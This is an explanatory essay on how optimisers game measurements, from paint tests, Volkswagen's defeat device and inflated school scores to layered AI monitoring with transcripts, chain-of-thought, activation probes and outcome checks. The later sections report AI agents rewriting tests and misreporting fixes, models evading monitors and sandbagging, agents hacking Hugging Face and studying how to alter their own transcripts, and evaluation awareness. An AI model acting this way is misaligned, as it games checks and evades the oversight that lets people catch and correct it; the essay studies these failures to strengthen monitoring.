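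Selection also changes how likely a passing paint is to be good. If 90% of the paints that reach the factory are good and nobody has searched for a way past the tests, only about one passing paint in 9,000 is bad. If the supplier instead draws recipes from a pool in which one in 10,000 is good, and the good ones always pass, about ten bad recipes pass for every good one, even though the tests are just as accurate.

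A fourth independent test that misses 10% of bad paints makes the search ten times longer. That is a serious obstacle if each trial takes a week, but a small one if a computer can run a million trials overnight. The search is shorter when the tests share reasons for missing a bad paint. With β = 0.1, the three tests together miss 1.07% of bad paints, and the supplier has an even chance of success after 65 tries.

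### What averaging leaves behind

Many measurements produce a score instead of a pass or a fail, and people often average several scores to choose the best option. Each channel's reading can be split into three parts:

reading = true value + shared error + own error

Each channel's measurement of an option contains an error common to all the channels and an error of its own. Averaging the channels shrinks only the separate errors. Someone who picks the option with the highest average therefore favours options with a large positive shared error as well as those with a high true value.

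Suppose, as an invented example, that true values and shared errors each have a standard deviation of 1, each measurement's own errors have a standard deviation of 2, and all are normally distributed with a mean of zero. An optimiser picks, from 1,000 options, the one with the highest average across its measurements. The table gives the typical make-up of the winner's average, in rounded figures.

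| Channels averaged | Winner's average reading | True value | Shared error | Own errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.9 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 5.3 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 0.1 |

Adding channels raises the winner's true value from 1.3 to 2.3, but the shared error grows by the same amount because selection no longer favours each channel's own errors. With four channels, the winner scores 5.6 but has a true value of 1.9. A fifth channel that is free of the shared error and played no part in the choice would read about 1.9 on average, exposing the gap.

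*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes two of the mechanisms that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished behind Goodhart's law. Regressional Goodhart needs only an imperfect correlation between the measure and the goal. It is mild because stronger selection still finds better options. In extremal Goodhart, which is more dangerous, selection pushes outside the range where the correlation holds.

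Suppose, leaving aside each channel's own errors, that one option in a thousand exploits a flaw that all the channels share, which adds 10 to every reading. An optimiser who looks at ten options will rarely come across the flaw, and the winner's true value averages about 1.1. With 100 options it averages 1.6. With 5,000 options, at least one almost certainly exploits the flaw and wins because of it, so the average true value drops to about 0.8 even though the winner's score is much higher.

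El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends on how often very large errors occur. They call Goodhart's law weak when further selection on the measure is useless for the goal, and strong when it does harm. The strong form is more likely when errors have a long tail, in which rare values are enormous. Ordinary testing gives the least information about that tail because it seldom includes the rare options that a determined search would find.

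### Effort moves to what earns a reward

People can also satisfy a set of measurements by changing what they work on. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) modelled an employer who can measure some of a worker's tasks but not others. One of their examples is a teacher who divides time between basic skills, which a test measures, and reasoning, which it doesn't. A bonus for test scores makes the teacher work harder on basic skills and may take time away from reasoning.

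If the test measures basic skills perfectly, the best bonus for each unit of basic skills is

B₁ − B₂d

Here B₁ is the value of another unit of basic skills, B₂ is the value of another unit of reasoning, and d is the amount of reasoning that each extra unit of basic skills displaces. If B₁ is 3, B₂ is 4 and d is 0.5, the best bonus is 1, a third of B₁. If d rises to 0.75, the best bonus is zero. Random error in the test reduces any positive bonus further, because the teacher wants compensation for bearing the risk. If teaching one skill makes it easier to teach the other, d is negative and the bonus should be larger.

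Holmstrom and Milgrom use the same reasoning to explain why homeowners often pay a builder a fixed price with no bonus for finishing on time. Homeowners can easily measure lateness but not attention to detail, and a bonus for speed would draw effort away from the details. The argument depends on builders and teachers doing some good work without a bonus, which is a reasonable assumption for most jobs but not all.

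Three separate tests of basic skills would not solve the teacher's problem, even if their errors were independent, because all three leave out reasoning. Adding a rough measure of reasoning could help more than adding another two accurate arithmetic tests.

### Hiding how the measurements count

An employer who measures both tasks still has to decide how much each one counts. Workers who know the weights can put their effort where it earns them the most. *U.S. News* published the weights behind its law school rankings, and some schools responded by cutting full-time places to raise their median entrance scores, or creating jobs for their own graduates.

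Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, asked when it helps to keep the weights on different measures uncertain. They trace the idea to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that civil service candidates should not know which parts of a subject the examiners would test. In their model, an employer wants a worker to do two tasks but doesn't know which one the worker finds easier. If the weights are known and pay rises in proportion to performance, the employer can't get both kinds of worker to put effort into both tasks, even by offering a choice of contracts.

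The employer can instead promise to toss a coin after the work is done and use the result to choose which task gets more weight. Suppose that, for the same effort, a worker can produce either ten units of the easy task or 4.8 units of each task, and that the chosen task pays $10 a unit while the other pays nothing. Ten units of the easy task will earn either $100 or nothing, an average of $50, while an even split will earn $48 for certain. A worker who doesn't mind risk will do only the easy task, but one who dislikes risk will probably give up the extra $2 on average to be safe.

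Risk-averse workers want higher pay to accept the uncertainty. Ederer and colleagues find that random weights beat known ones when workers only slightly prefer one task to the other, when workers strongly dislike risk and the measurements contain little noise, or when the errors in the two measurements are highly correlated. Known weights are better if the employer already knows which task the worker prefers, if workers are nearly indifferent to risk, or if the employer has little need for balance between the tasks. When a job has many parts, the employer can save money by rewarding a random few.

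The method therefore depends on the optimiser being averse to risk. A bad draw matters much less to a large firm with hundreds of products, or to a program that can make thousands of attempts, because good and bad draws average out. Random weights also do not protect against an error that all the measurements share. A paint that exploits a flaw common to all three tests will pass whichever test the factory picks.

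### Clean in the laboratory, dirty on the road

A *held-back measurement* is used only for checking, never to reward or shape what it measures. The optimiser has had no reason to adjust for it, so it can show how far the rewarded measurements have drifted from the state they are meant to track. The best-known case involves diesel cars.

American regulators approved new cars using a laboratory test in which the car follows a fixed pattern of speeds on rollers. For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) fitted three diesel cars with portable instruments and drove them on five routes in California. They measured nitrogen oxides (NOx), which harm the lungs and help form smog. The legal limit for NOx was about 0.043 grams per kilometre. Two of the cars also went through the standard test at a state laboratory, and WVU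 Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identifies both as Volkswagens.

| Car | NOx in the laboratory | NOx on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen with a NOx trap | About half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Volkswagen with urea injection | About 40% of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| Third car, also with urea injection | No laboratory test in the study | Within the limit, except about 10 times over it in hills |

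Hard driving could produce part of such a gap, as the third car's result in the hills suggests. But the road tests started with warm engines, which normally emit less NOx than engines started cold, as in the laboratory test. The cars' diagnostic systems reported no faults. The second Volkswagen averaged six times the limit on a trip of nearly 4,000 km. But it stayed below the limit on flat stretches at a steady speed, so the equipment could evidently control NOx under some conditions. Thompson and colleagues drew no general conclusion from three cars and did not accuse anyone of cheating.

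According to Thiruvengadam (2019), the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), the research group that paid for the project, originally wanted to show European lawmakers that diesel cars could have low NOx emissions. The final report appeared in May 2014. On 3 September 2015, Volkswagen engineers admitted to California's regulator that they had used a "defeat device", software that recognised the laboratory test and fully ran the emission controls only during it.

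The laboratory's instruments correctly showed that the cars were clean while they stood on the rollers. A second gas analyser from another maker would have given the same result, and so would a second laboratory that used the same test. All of these measurements shared the test conditions, which the software could recognise. The road measurements were much rougher, but they were not made under those conditions.

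### School tests that count and one that doesn't

Schools offer more systematic evidence because American pupils take some tests that affect their schools and others that hardly do. In the 1990s Kentucky introduced a state test, KIRIS, with rewards and sanctions for schools. Education Week (1998) reported that the state had promised teachers money for better results.

Scores on Kentucky's KIRIS test rose quickly. Teachers surveyed for *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996) credited the early gains much more to familiarity with the test and preparation for it than to better knowledge or skills. RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores*, by Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron, then examined whether the gains were real. Koretz later described the test in *Education Week* (2008) as the source of some of the most serious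 score inflation researchers had found.

Koretz compares a test to an opinion poll. A poll samples a thousand voters to learn about millions, and a test uses a few dozen questions to learn about knowledge of a whole subject. This works as long as nobody treats the sample differently from the rest. If teachers concentrate on the topics the test usually covers, the score rises faster than knowledge of the subject. This can happen even when every question matches the curriculum, as Kentucky's were meant to.

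The size of the effect is clearer in Texas. Pupils there had to pass the state test to finish high school, and the results affected teachers' evaluations and sometimes their pay. In *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000) compared gains on the state test with gains on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test given to a sample of pupils with no rewards attached. Between 1994 and 1998, the reading scores of fourth-graders (about ten years old) rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations on the state test, depending on ethnic group. On NAEP they rose by 0.13 for white pupils and 0.15 for others, and much of that rise matched a national trend.

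Some of the improvement in Texas was real. In fourth-grade mathematics, NAEP scores rose by 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations over four years, more than they rose nationally, although the state test again showed larger gains. The two tests also differ in content, and pupils may not try as hard on NAEP because it doesn't count. Klein and colleagues reply that low effort should be about the same every year, so it would lower the scores without hiding an improvement.

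*Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) compared state tests with NAEP across the country from 2009 to 2024, leaving out the change over the pandemic. State tests showed about 0.05 standard deviations more progress every two years than NAEP did. Part of the gap may reflect skills that a state's schools teach and NAEP doesn't cover, rather than inflation.

NAEP tests only about 1,750 pupils in each state for each subject and grade, whereas the state tests include nearly every pupil. Because of NAEP's small samples, random error makes up more than half of the variation between states in its two-year changes since 2015. The researchers therefore estimated how well each source, or a combination, would reveal a state's true change on NAEP.

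| Estimate of a state's two-year change | Typical error, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| State test as reported | 0.087 |
| State test after subtracting its average bias | 0.072 |
| NAEP as reported | 0.046 |
| State test, corrected and pulled towards the average | 0.025 |
| Both tests combined in the same way | 0.022 |

An inflated test can remain useful if a held-back test shows how to correct it. The improvement is less impressive than it looks, because true changes vary little between states. Assuming every state made the average change would bring the typical error down to about 0.032. The correction also needs regular updating. The gap between the tests rose from close to zero in 2011–2013 to 0.085 in 2013–2015, though few states had comparable tests in the later period.

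### Official growth and light seen from space

National governments also assess their own performance when they publish economic growth figures. The officials who compile such statistics can have a strong incentive to please their superiors. According to the Becker Friedman Institute's *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, the Soviet authorities executed the civil servants in charge of the 1937 census after it gave unwelcome results.

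Satellites provide a separate measure of economic activity, because richer places usually give off more light at night. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared official growth with the growth in light. For the same increase in light, autocracies reported more growth than democracies. The estimates imply that autocracies overstate annual growth by about 35%, so one whose economy grew by 3% would report about 4%. The difference was larger where governments had more reason to exaggerate or faced fewer constraints.

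This inference assumes that the relation between light and output doesn't differ between the two groups for some innocent reason. Autocracies might have more heavy industry, for example, or might already have connected most homes to electricity. In an earlier draft, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (2018), Martinez tested several such explanations, including the quality of statistical offices, and found that they could not explain the pattern. It is hard to rule out every such difference, but an innocent explanation would also have to account for why the gap was larger in years of low growth and before elections.

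Chan and colleagues used the same kind of data and found that democratic governments over-report growth too. An overstatement of about 1% preceded a rise of about 0.5% in the share of voters who intended to support the government. If democracies and autocracies both exaggerate, the 35% measures only how much more autocracies do so.

Night-time light is also a crude measure of any one country's growth. *Measuring Economic Growth from Outer Space* (Henderson, Storeygard and Weil, 2012) combines it with official figures, and the best estimate gives the two roughly equal weight even for countries with poor national accounts. Satellite evidence is therefore better at revealing a pattern across many countries than at proving that one government lied in one year.

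### When the check starts to count

When a check works well, people want to tie rewards to it. *Educational Measurement* (2026), a reference work on testing, warns test designers to expect this, because school accountability systems often adopt tests that were first used only for measurement. Road tests of diesel cars followed the same course. The ICCT (2014) gathered results from 15 cars and 97 road trips, and most of the European data came from members of a group that was planning to make road tests part of official approval. Since September 2017, new car models in the European Union have had to pass a road test.

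A road test that counts towards approval is better than a laboratory test that software can recognise. But carmakers now have a reason to study the road test's limits, such as the permitted temperatures and speeds, and design cars to suit them. The old gap between laboratory and road results revealed cheating because nobody had been rewarding performance on the road. Someone now needs another measurement, with no effect on approval, to find out how cars behave outside the new test's limits.

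A check can work even when people know about it. NAEP is well known in American education, but few teachers gain anything from raising its scores. A measurement becomes less reliable when people both understand it and benefit from satisfying it.

Even a simple rejection can help the supplier get past a test that the paint factory has kept back. Suppose the factory keeps back a fourth test and lets the supplier try again whenever a paint fails it. The supplier now has to pass four tests instead of three, and it will get past them all by searching for longer. If the factory instead ends the contract after one failure, the supplier cannot try again. Developers face a similar choice when they decide whether to train an AI model against the monitors that judge it.

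Neal (2013), in *The Consequences of Using One Assessment System To Pursue Two Objectives*, proposes permanently separate school tests for tracking achievement and determining rewards. To compare one year's pupils with the next, test makers need some questions whose difficulty they already know, so they reuse old questions or try new ones out in advance. In many systems, at least 20% of the questions come from the previous year's test, which lets teachers drill pupils on old papers. Neal's test for determining rewards would instead use new questions and unpredictable formats. It would be harder to coach for but could not show whether pupils were improving from year to year.

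Gaming does not always ruin a measurement. Many applicants to American graduate schools pay to be coached for the Graduate Record Exam, and the coaching probably teaches them little of lasting value. Neal points out that the scores could still rank applicants correctly if stronger students learn the tricks at least as easily as others do. If everybody gains 20 points from coaching, the order stays the same. The gains make the scores misleading when some applicants gain more than others, or when someone uses the scores to judge whether the whole group has improved.

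### When faking costs more than the real thing

Diverse measurements can still discourage an optimiser who understands all of them. They do so when

cheapest way to fake every channel + expected penalty > cost of producing the good state

Suppose it costs the supplier $200,000 to develop a paint that lasts, and $100 to test each bad recipe. Against three independent tests, finding a bad paint that passes takes 1,000 tries on average and costs $100,000, so cheating is cheaper if we ignore penalties. A fourth independent test raises the expected cost of cheating to $1 million, so developing the good paint becomes cheaper. If each try cost only $1, the same protection would take six tests.

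If a shared flaw lets 1% of bad paints through however many tests there are, the supplier needs only about 100 tries to find one that passes. At $100 each, that costs $10,000, and adding more tests with the same flaw will not raise the cost. The left side of the condition therefore depends on the lowest cost of satisfying all the channels together, which may be far less than the cost of fooling each one separately.

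Volkswagen's engineers could write the cheating software once and install it in every car, whereas cleaner driving would have placed demands on each car's emission controls throughout its life. More laboratory tests would have made cheating hardly any harder. But the only dependable way to pass a surprise measurement of a customer's exhaust is to emit little NOx in ordinary driving. Similarly, the best way for pupils to prepare for an exam that might cover any part of the syllabus is to learn the subject.

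Night lights are a less secure measure of economic growth than they seem. Money and Banking's *Illuminating GDP* suggests that if observers routinely corrected official growth figures with satellite data, governments might improve their statistics. They might also install street lamps to raise the satellite reading. A government that wanted to fake a single good year could light empty roads for much less than it would cost to produce real growth, although it would also have to explain why rail freight and tax receipts had not grown. Each of those records makes the deception harder, provided that the government does not compile them all itself.

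The condition gives no protection when the optimiser has no way to produce the good state. Parmalat could not recover billions of euros that it had never had, so its insiders only had to weigh the effort and risk of forging a bank's letter against what they stood to gain.

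## What does each layer of AI monitoring observe?

Developers have no single instrument for predicting whether an AI model will behave acceptably after release. The model may work as an agent, running commands and sending messages for hours with nobody watching. A *monitor* is a person, rule or model that checks whether such behaviour is acceptable, and different monitors use different evidence.

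Suppose a company asks an agent to repair a payroll program that fails one of its tests. The agent rewrites the test so that the faulty program passes, then reports that it has fixed the program. Any of these channels might reveal what happened:

| Channel | What it observes | What might reveal the cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural tests before release | Conduct in situations that the developer sets up | The agent altering a test in a similar practice task |
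| Review of actions and transcripts | Commands, messages and their results | The command that changed the test |
| Chain of thought | The text the model writes while reasoning | A sentence planning the change |
| Activation probe | The model's internal numerical states | A pattern typical of false statements |
| Translation of activations | The same internal states, turned into text | A description that mentions a fake repair |
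| Outcome checks | Results outside the model | An employee who receives the wrong pay |

### Tests before release

In a behavioural test, the developer puts the model into a prepared situation and records what it does. The developer can repeat the test thousands of times and compare one model with another. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results for Astra, which the company released in September 2026, and for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. These are the failure rates on three of the tests, with both models at their highest reasoning setting:

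| Situation | What counts as failure | Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second model has just blocked a command as unsafe | Trying to get round the block | 5% | 0% |
| An error message or content rule bars the way | Looking for another way to do the same thing | 64% | 19% |
| A very hard hacking puzzle has an easier prize planted in the equipment around it | Attacking the planted prize | 55.4% | 0% |

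OpenAI built the first two tests after finishing Astra's training, so it could not have trained Astra to pass them. OpenAI cautions that finding no attacks on two planted services during unusually hard puzzles is limited evidence about other boundaries.

Prepared situations also cover only the failures that somebody has thought of. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks and available to a limited number of staff. The model failed in new ways that the pre-release tests had not captured, so OpenAI paused access and turned those failures into tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes using fixed tests for known risks and adding adversarial auditing, in which investigators search for conditions that make a model misbehave.

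### Why evaluation awareness weakens every test

A model has *evaluation awareness* when it recognises that someone is testing it, whether or not it says so. If it behaves better when it recognises a test, its scores are weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Volkswagen's software made laboratory emissions tests unreliable in the same way. A model can do this without deliberately planning to, because training may have rewarded good behaviour in situations that look like tests.

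Suppose a developer has ten tests, each of which would catch a badly behaved model half the time. If the tests fail independently, the model has about one chance in 1,000 of passing all ten. But the tests may share clues that they are tests, such as made-up company names or a suspiciously easy chance to misbehave. If there is a 20% chance that the model detects those clues and behaves well throughout, its chance of passing every test is at least 20%. As in the beta-factor model, adding more tests with the same clues would not bring that chance below 20%.

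A model's awareness that it is being tested doesn't prove that a good score is misleading, because the model might have behaved just as well in real use. A developer can't tell from the score alone, but can make the tests more realistic, compare the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use, or look for signs of awareness in its reasoning and internal states.

### Reading what the agent did

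A transcript records an agent's messages, commands and results. Reviewing transcripts from real work avoids the artificial setting of a test and can reveal misconduct that no tester predicted. If the payroll agent changed the test file, the transcript contains the command, whatever the agent claims in its final report.

A harmful command often looks innocent, though. Programmers change tests for good reasons, and a reviewer may not know that the original test was correct. Harm can also build up over many steps that would each pass inspection, so OpenAI responded to the failures of its long-running model partly by monitoring whole sequences of actions. Reviewing actions afterwards can limit the damage but can't prevent the first harmful act.

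Someone also has to read the transcripts that monitoring collects. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a hacking benchmark broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evaluation group METR investigated. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (tokens are the words and word fragments that models read and write). METR gave much of the reading to AI models, at a cost of roughly $400,000, and its staff were then unsure how far to trust those models' accounts. A model that reads transcripts is another step between the agents' behaviour and the people monitoring it, and it may share blind spots with the model that wrote them.

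The agent must also be unable to edit the transcript, because a record it can edit is not an independent channel. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) recounts METR's finding that agents in this incident had studied how to alter their own transcripts.

### Reading the reasoning

A *chain of thought* is the text that a language model writes while reasoning, before its answer or action. It can reveal a plan before the agent carries it out, and it can explain an otherwise ambiguous action. A reviewer who sees only that the payroll agent changed a test may assume the test was out of date, but the chain of thought might show that the agent changed it to make the failure disappear.

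A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can read only what the model writes down. The model can take simple steps internally without writing them, and its written reasoning may leave out what actually drove the decision. Training can also change what the model writes, particularly if developers reward reasoning that looks good.

Astra's chain of thought is less useful to a monitor than that of its predecessor, Sol. OpenAI found that Astra controls what it writes there better than Sol does and is less likely to include anything incriminating. Gizmodo quotes the system card as saying that merely telling the model about a monitor can make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately, which leaves the monitor less to read. But shorter reasoning can't be the whole explanation. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that when OpenAI compared outputs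 of the same length, Astra still did significantly worse than Sol at most of the lengths tested.

When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected. It also got past the company's internal monitors on some sabotage tasks. OpenAI saw no sign of reasoning hidden inside innocent-looking text, and infers that evasion may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. Most of this evidence comes from tests that told the model to hide, so it shows Astra's abilities more than its tendencies. As models improve, however, more tasks will need little written reasoning. Lindsey (2026) notes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

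The change also makes one of OpenAI's more encouraging results harder to interpret. The company simulated Astra's conduct on more than 54,000 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. Astra received about 53% fewer flags than Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. But OpenAI identified misbehaviour in this simulation by judging the chain of thought, which reveals less in Astra's case.

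In an invented example, Sol misbehaves in 100 tasks and its reasoning reveals 80 of them, while Astra misbehaves in 60 and its reasoning reveals 40. The number of flags halves, but misbehaviour falls by only 40%. If Astra's reasoning revealed only 40% of cases, flags would halve even if Astra misbehaved as often as Sol. Astra also did better in the tests with the blocked command and the planted prize, which count what the models did, so some of the improvement is probably real. However, a model may recognise that these are tests.

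### Probing the model's internal states

As a language model processes text, each layer of its network produces lists of numbers called activations. An *activation probe* is a small classifier that takes these activations as input. Researchers train it on labelled examples, such as true and false statements, until it finds a pattern that separates the two. Running a probe takes little extra compute because the model has already computed the activations, and the probe doesn't depend on the model writing anything suspicious.

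A probe gives a score without a reason. It detects only the property it learned from its training examples, and a pattern that works on short invented conversations may not work during a day of programming.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, tried to overcome that second weakness with more varied data. They trained probes on 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds. To avoid arguing over what counts as deception, they looked for knowing falsehoods, which are statements the model believes to be false. Each training transcript contains the evidence needed to tell whether the model made such a statement. For instance, a tool might return one figure and the model then tell the user another. They estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong.

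To check an agent, researchers add a question after each step, such as whether the agent did anything the user hadn't asked for. They run the probe once with the answer "Yes" filled in and once with "No", then take the difference between the two scores to cancel out anything in the setting that raises both equally.

They then tested the probes on simulated office and computing tasks from two collections, SHADE-Arena and BashArena. In some runs, they also instructed the agent to carry out a hidden side task. They report the results as AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen bad step scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, where guessing would give 50%.

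| Monitor | SHADE-Arena | BashArena |
|---|---|---|
| Best probe | 98.7% | 98.0% |
| Best language model reading the agent's actions | 97.7% | 97.6% |

The probes perform only slightly better than the other monitors, but they cost far less to run. Those monitors could not read the agent's reasoning, so the comparison doesn't show that probes outperform monitors that can. It also leaves out some leading commercial models, including Claude Opus 5.5, because they refused too many of the requests.

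Hollinsworth and colleagues tested a probe on a case where reading the text could not have helped. Two models denied having a certain goal, but training had given one of them that goal, so only its denials were lies. With the reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, yet a probe on the models' activations told the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 99.5%. At a fixed threshold, it caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials. Activations can therefore carry information that the transcript lacks, which makes probes a useful addition to monitors that read text.

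Even that error rate is too high for a probe to work alone. If one statement in 1,000 is a lie, a probe with those figures raises about 32 false alarms for every lie it catches.

The training data are also mostly artificial. Only 5.5% of the transcripts contain any reasoning, and for nearly all the models in the study, other models or people wrote the text. The agents with side tasks were following instructions, and a model that came to misbehave on its own might have different activations. An agent can also do harm without knowingly lying about it. If it believes the user wanted the harmful action, it can honestly answer that it did only what the user wanted.

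### Turning activations into words

An investigator can use a probe's score to decide where to look, but not to learn what was happening in the model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method Anthropic developed to explain activations in readable text. It uses two language models, both starting as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives one activation and writes a description of it. The reconstructor receives only that description and tries to reproduce the original activation.

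Training makes the reconstruction as accurate as possible. If h is the original list of numbers and ĥ is the reconstruction, the quantity to minimise, called the loss, is

average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

This is the sum of the squared differences between the two lists, averaged over many activations. The verbaliser earns more reward when its description leads to a smaller error, so it learns to include whatever helps the reconstructor. Researchers then compare the loss with the error from always guessing the average activation:

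share of variance explained = 1 − loss ÷ error from guessing the average

The finished systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so each description leaves out a good deal of the activation, which could include the part an investigator needs.

The loss doesn't require the description to be true or even readable, so the two models could in principle learn a private code. To keep the text in ordinary language, the researchers first trained both models on summaries written by another Claude model, which brought the score to 0.3–0.4. During the main training, they also penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far from ordinary output.

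Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In some cases, the descriptions indicated that the model believed it was being tested, although it had not written this. A monitor that read only the chain of thought would have recorded no evaluation awareness in those cases.

Nobody can directly observe what a model believes, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measure varied as it should. Signs of test awareness appeared more often in test transcripts than in real use, and became less common when they rewrote test material to be more realistic. Both results support the measure, but both would also appear if the activations reflected only the text's resemblance to a test and this had no effect on what the model did.

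On other questions, the researchers had stronger checks. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. The prompt mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian after the researchers changed that to champagne. They then searched the training data, a separate source from the activations, and traced the fault to examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in a foreign language.

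The researchers also changed the model's output by editing a description of its activations. When Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyming couplet about a carrot, the description mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse, used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a change in the activations, and applied that change to the model. When the change was strong enough, the model ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" instead about half the time. The edit could have this effect only if the description was related to the model's workings.

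The verbaliser's descriptions also contain made-up details. For a passage about a royal dynasty, a description may name a king whom the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions usually get the theme right even when the specifics are false. A claim that recurs at several neighbouring words is more likely to be true, but every repetition comes from the same verbaliser, so five repetitions are much weaker evidence than five independent sources. An investigator can use a description as a lead and look for evidence elsewhere.

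Some of the monitors that Anthropic runs on its deployed models now rely on tools that translate the models' internal activity into text. Lindsey wrote in a December 2026 update that the company's interpretability team, which studies how models work inside, didn't yet consider such tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. According to the update, the team is working on them urgently because reading what models write may become less effective as models do more of their thinking internally.

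### Checking what happened

Outcome checks test the result of the agent's work, regardless of what the agent wrote or thought. The payroll company could keep a set of hidden tests, with the correct pay for 50 employees, on a computer that the agent can't reach. An agent that altered only the visible test would fail the hidden ones. The company could also have the operating system log every file change somewhere the agent can't reach.

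Hidden tests catch errors only in what they cover, and they don't show whether a failure was dishonest or a mistake. Some results also appear too late for the tests to catch. If an agent leaves a security flaw in a program, the program may pass every test, and the flaw may go unnoticed until an attacker finds it months later.

Users' reactions are a looser kind of outcome check. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026), OpenAI had AI models search past ChatGPT conversations for users whose mood got worse, then judge whether ChatGPT had caused this. One user had asked for a spreadsheet macro in ambiguous words, and ChatGPT wrote code that removed entire rows. The code would not have looked wrong to a reviewer who read only the request. The mistake became clear when the user ran the code and complained that all the data had gone.

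Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely as others to contain a breach of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour. They are a good place to look for breaches, but if they are rare, searching only them would miss most breaches. For example, if moods worsen in 5% of conversations, and 4% of those contain a breach compared with 2% of the rest, the search would find less than a tenth of all breaches. It could also miss wrong but flattering advice, which may leave users pleased.

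Sheahan stresses that OpenAI uses users' mood only to choose conversations for closer inspection and doesn't train models to improve it. Mood would lose much of its value as a measurement if training rewarded models for making users cheerful.

### OpenAI's layers

No company can afford its most careful check on every step that every agent takes. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes how the company arranged its internal monitoring in October 2026, in layers that begin with the cheapest:

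| Layer | Who or what does the work |
|---|---|
| 0 | Activation probes |
| 1 | A model that reviews the case |
| 2 | An agent that investigates |
| 3 | A further automated investigation |
| Response | People |

The probes run on every token the model writes, and the system escalates suspicious cases for closer examination. A reviewing model can compare what the agent did with what the user asked for. An investigating agent can also use tools to look for evidence beyond the text it is given. Finally, the system alerts staff who can stop the work. OpenAI uses a similar system for outside customers whenever Astra uses tools. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* also describes safeguards other than monitoring, including isolated environments for models still in research and controls that block some actions outright.

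Layered monitoring saves money and spares people most of the false alarms. Suppose agents carry out a million tasks a day and a full review costs $1 per task. Reviewing everything would cost $1 million a day, but if probes flag 1% of tasks, reviewing only those costs $10,000.

Moving a case up only when the layer below flags it leads to more misses, because every layer has to detect the problem before a person hears of it. Three layers that each miss 10% of the bad cases they receive would together miss 27.1%, as would three leak detectors with the same miss rate if all three had to warn before anyone acted. Improving the investigating agent doesn't help with cases that the probes never flagged.

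A developer can estimate how many problems the first layer misses by also sending the reviewing model a random sample of the traffic that nothing has flagged. Suppose the probes flag 10,000 out of a million tasks, and the reviewing model finds 90 real problems among those flagged. The developer then sends it a random 5% of the other 990,000 tasks, and it finds five problems among those 49,500. That suggests there are about 100 problems in the unflagged traffic, more than the probes caught. Because the estimate is based on only five finds, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 230, but a larger sample would narrow that range.

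Random selection also helps when a model is good at keeping its probe scores low, because its tasks can still get a full review and the model cannot predict which ones will.

The sample measures the probes only against the reviewer's judgement. If the reviewing model overlooks the same problems as the probes, it will pass the sampled tasks that contain them, and the developer will conclude that the probes miss very little. OpenAI also tests its system with recorded incidents and simulated attacks, where the testers know which cases are bad without relying on the reviewer.

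## Do AI monitors make the same mistakes?

OpenAI's reviewing model may miss the same problems as its probes, and there is a similar risk whenever one language model checks another. Developers train most language models on much the same public text, so models from rival companies could share blind spots. In 2025 two research groups measured how much models' blind spots overlap.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares models' multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. Accurate models often agree because both are right, so the paper measures how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong.

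| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer if models picked at random | Same wrong answer in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 33% | 60% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 13% | 42% |

Every pair of models on HuggingFace and 97.5% of pairs on Helm agreed more often than chance. One model from Google and another from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, agreed more than others. More accurate models also agreed more, even when their makers and architectures differed.

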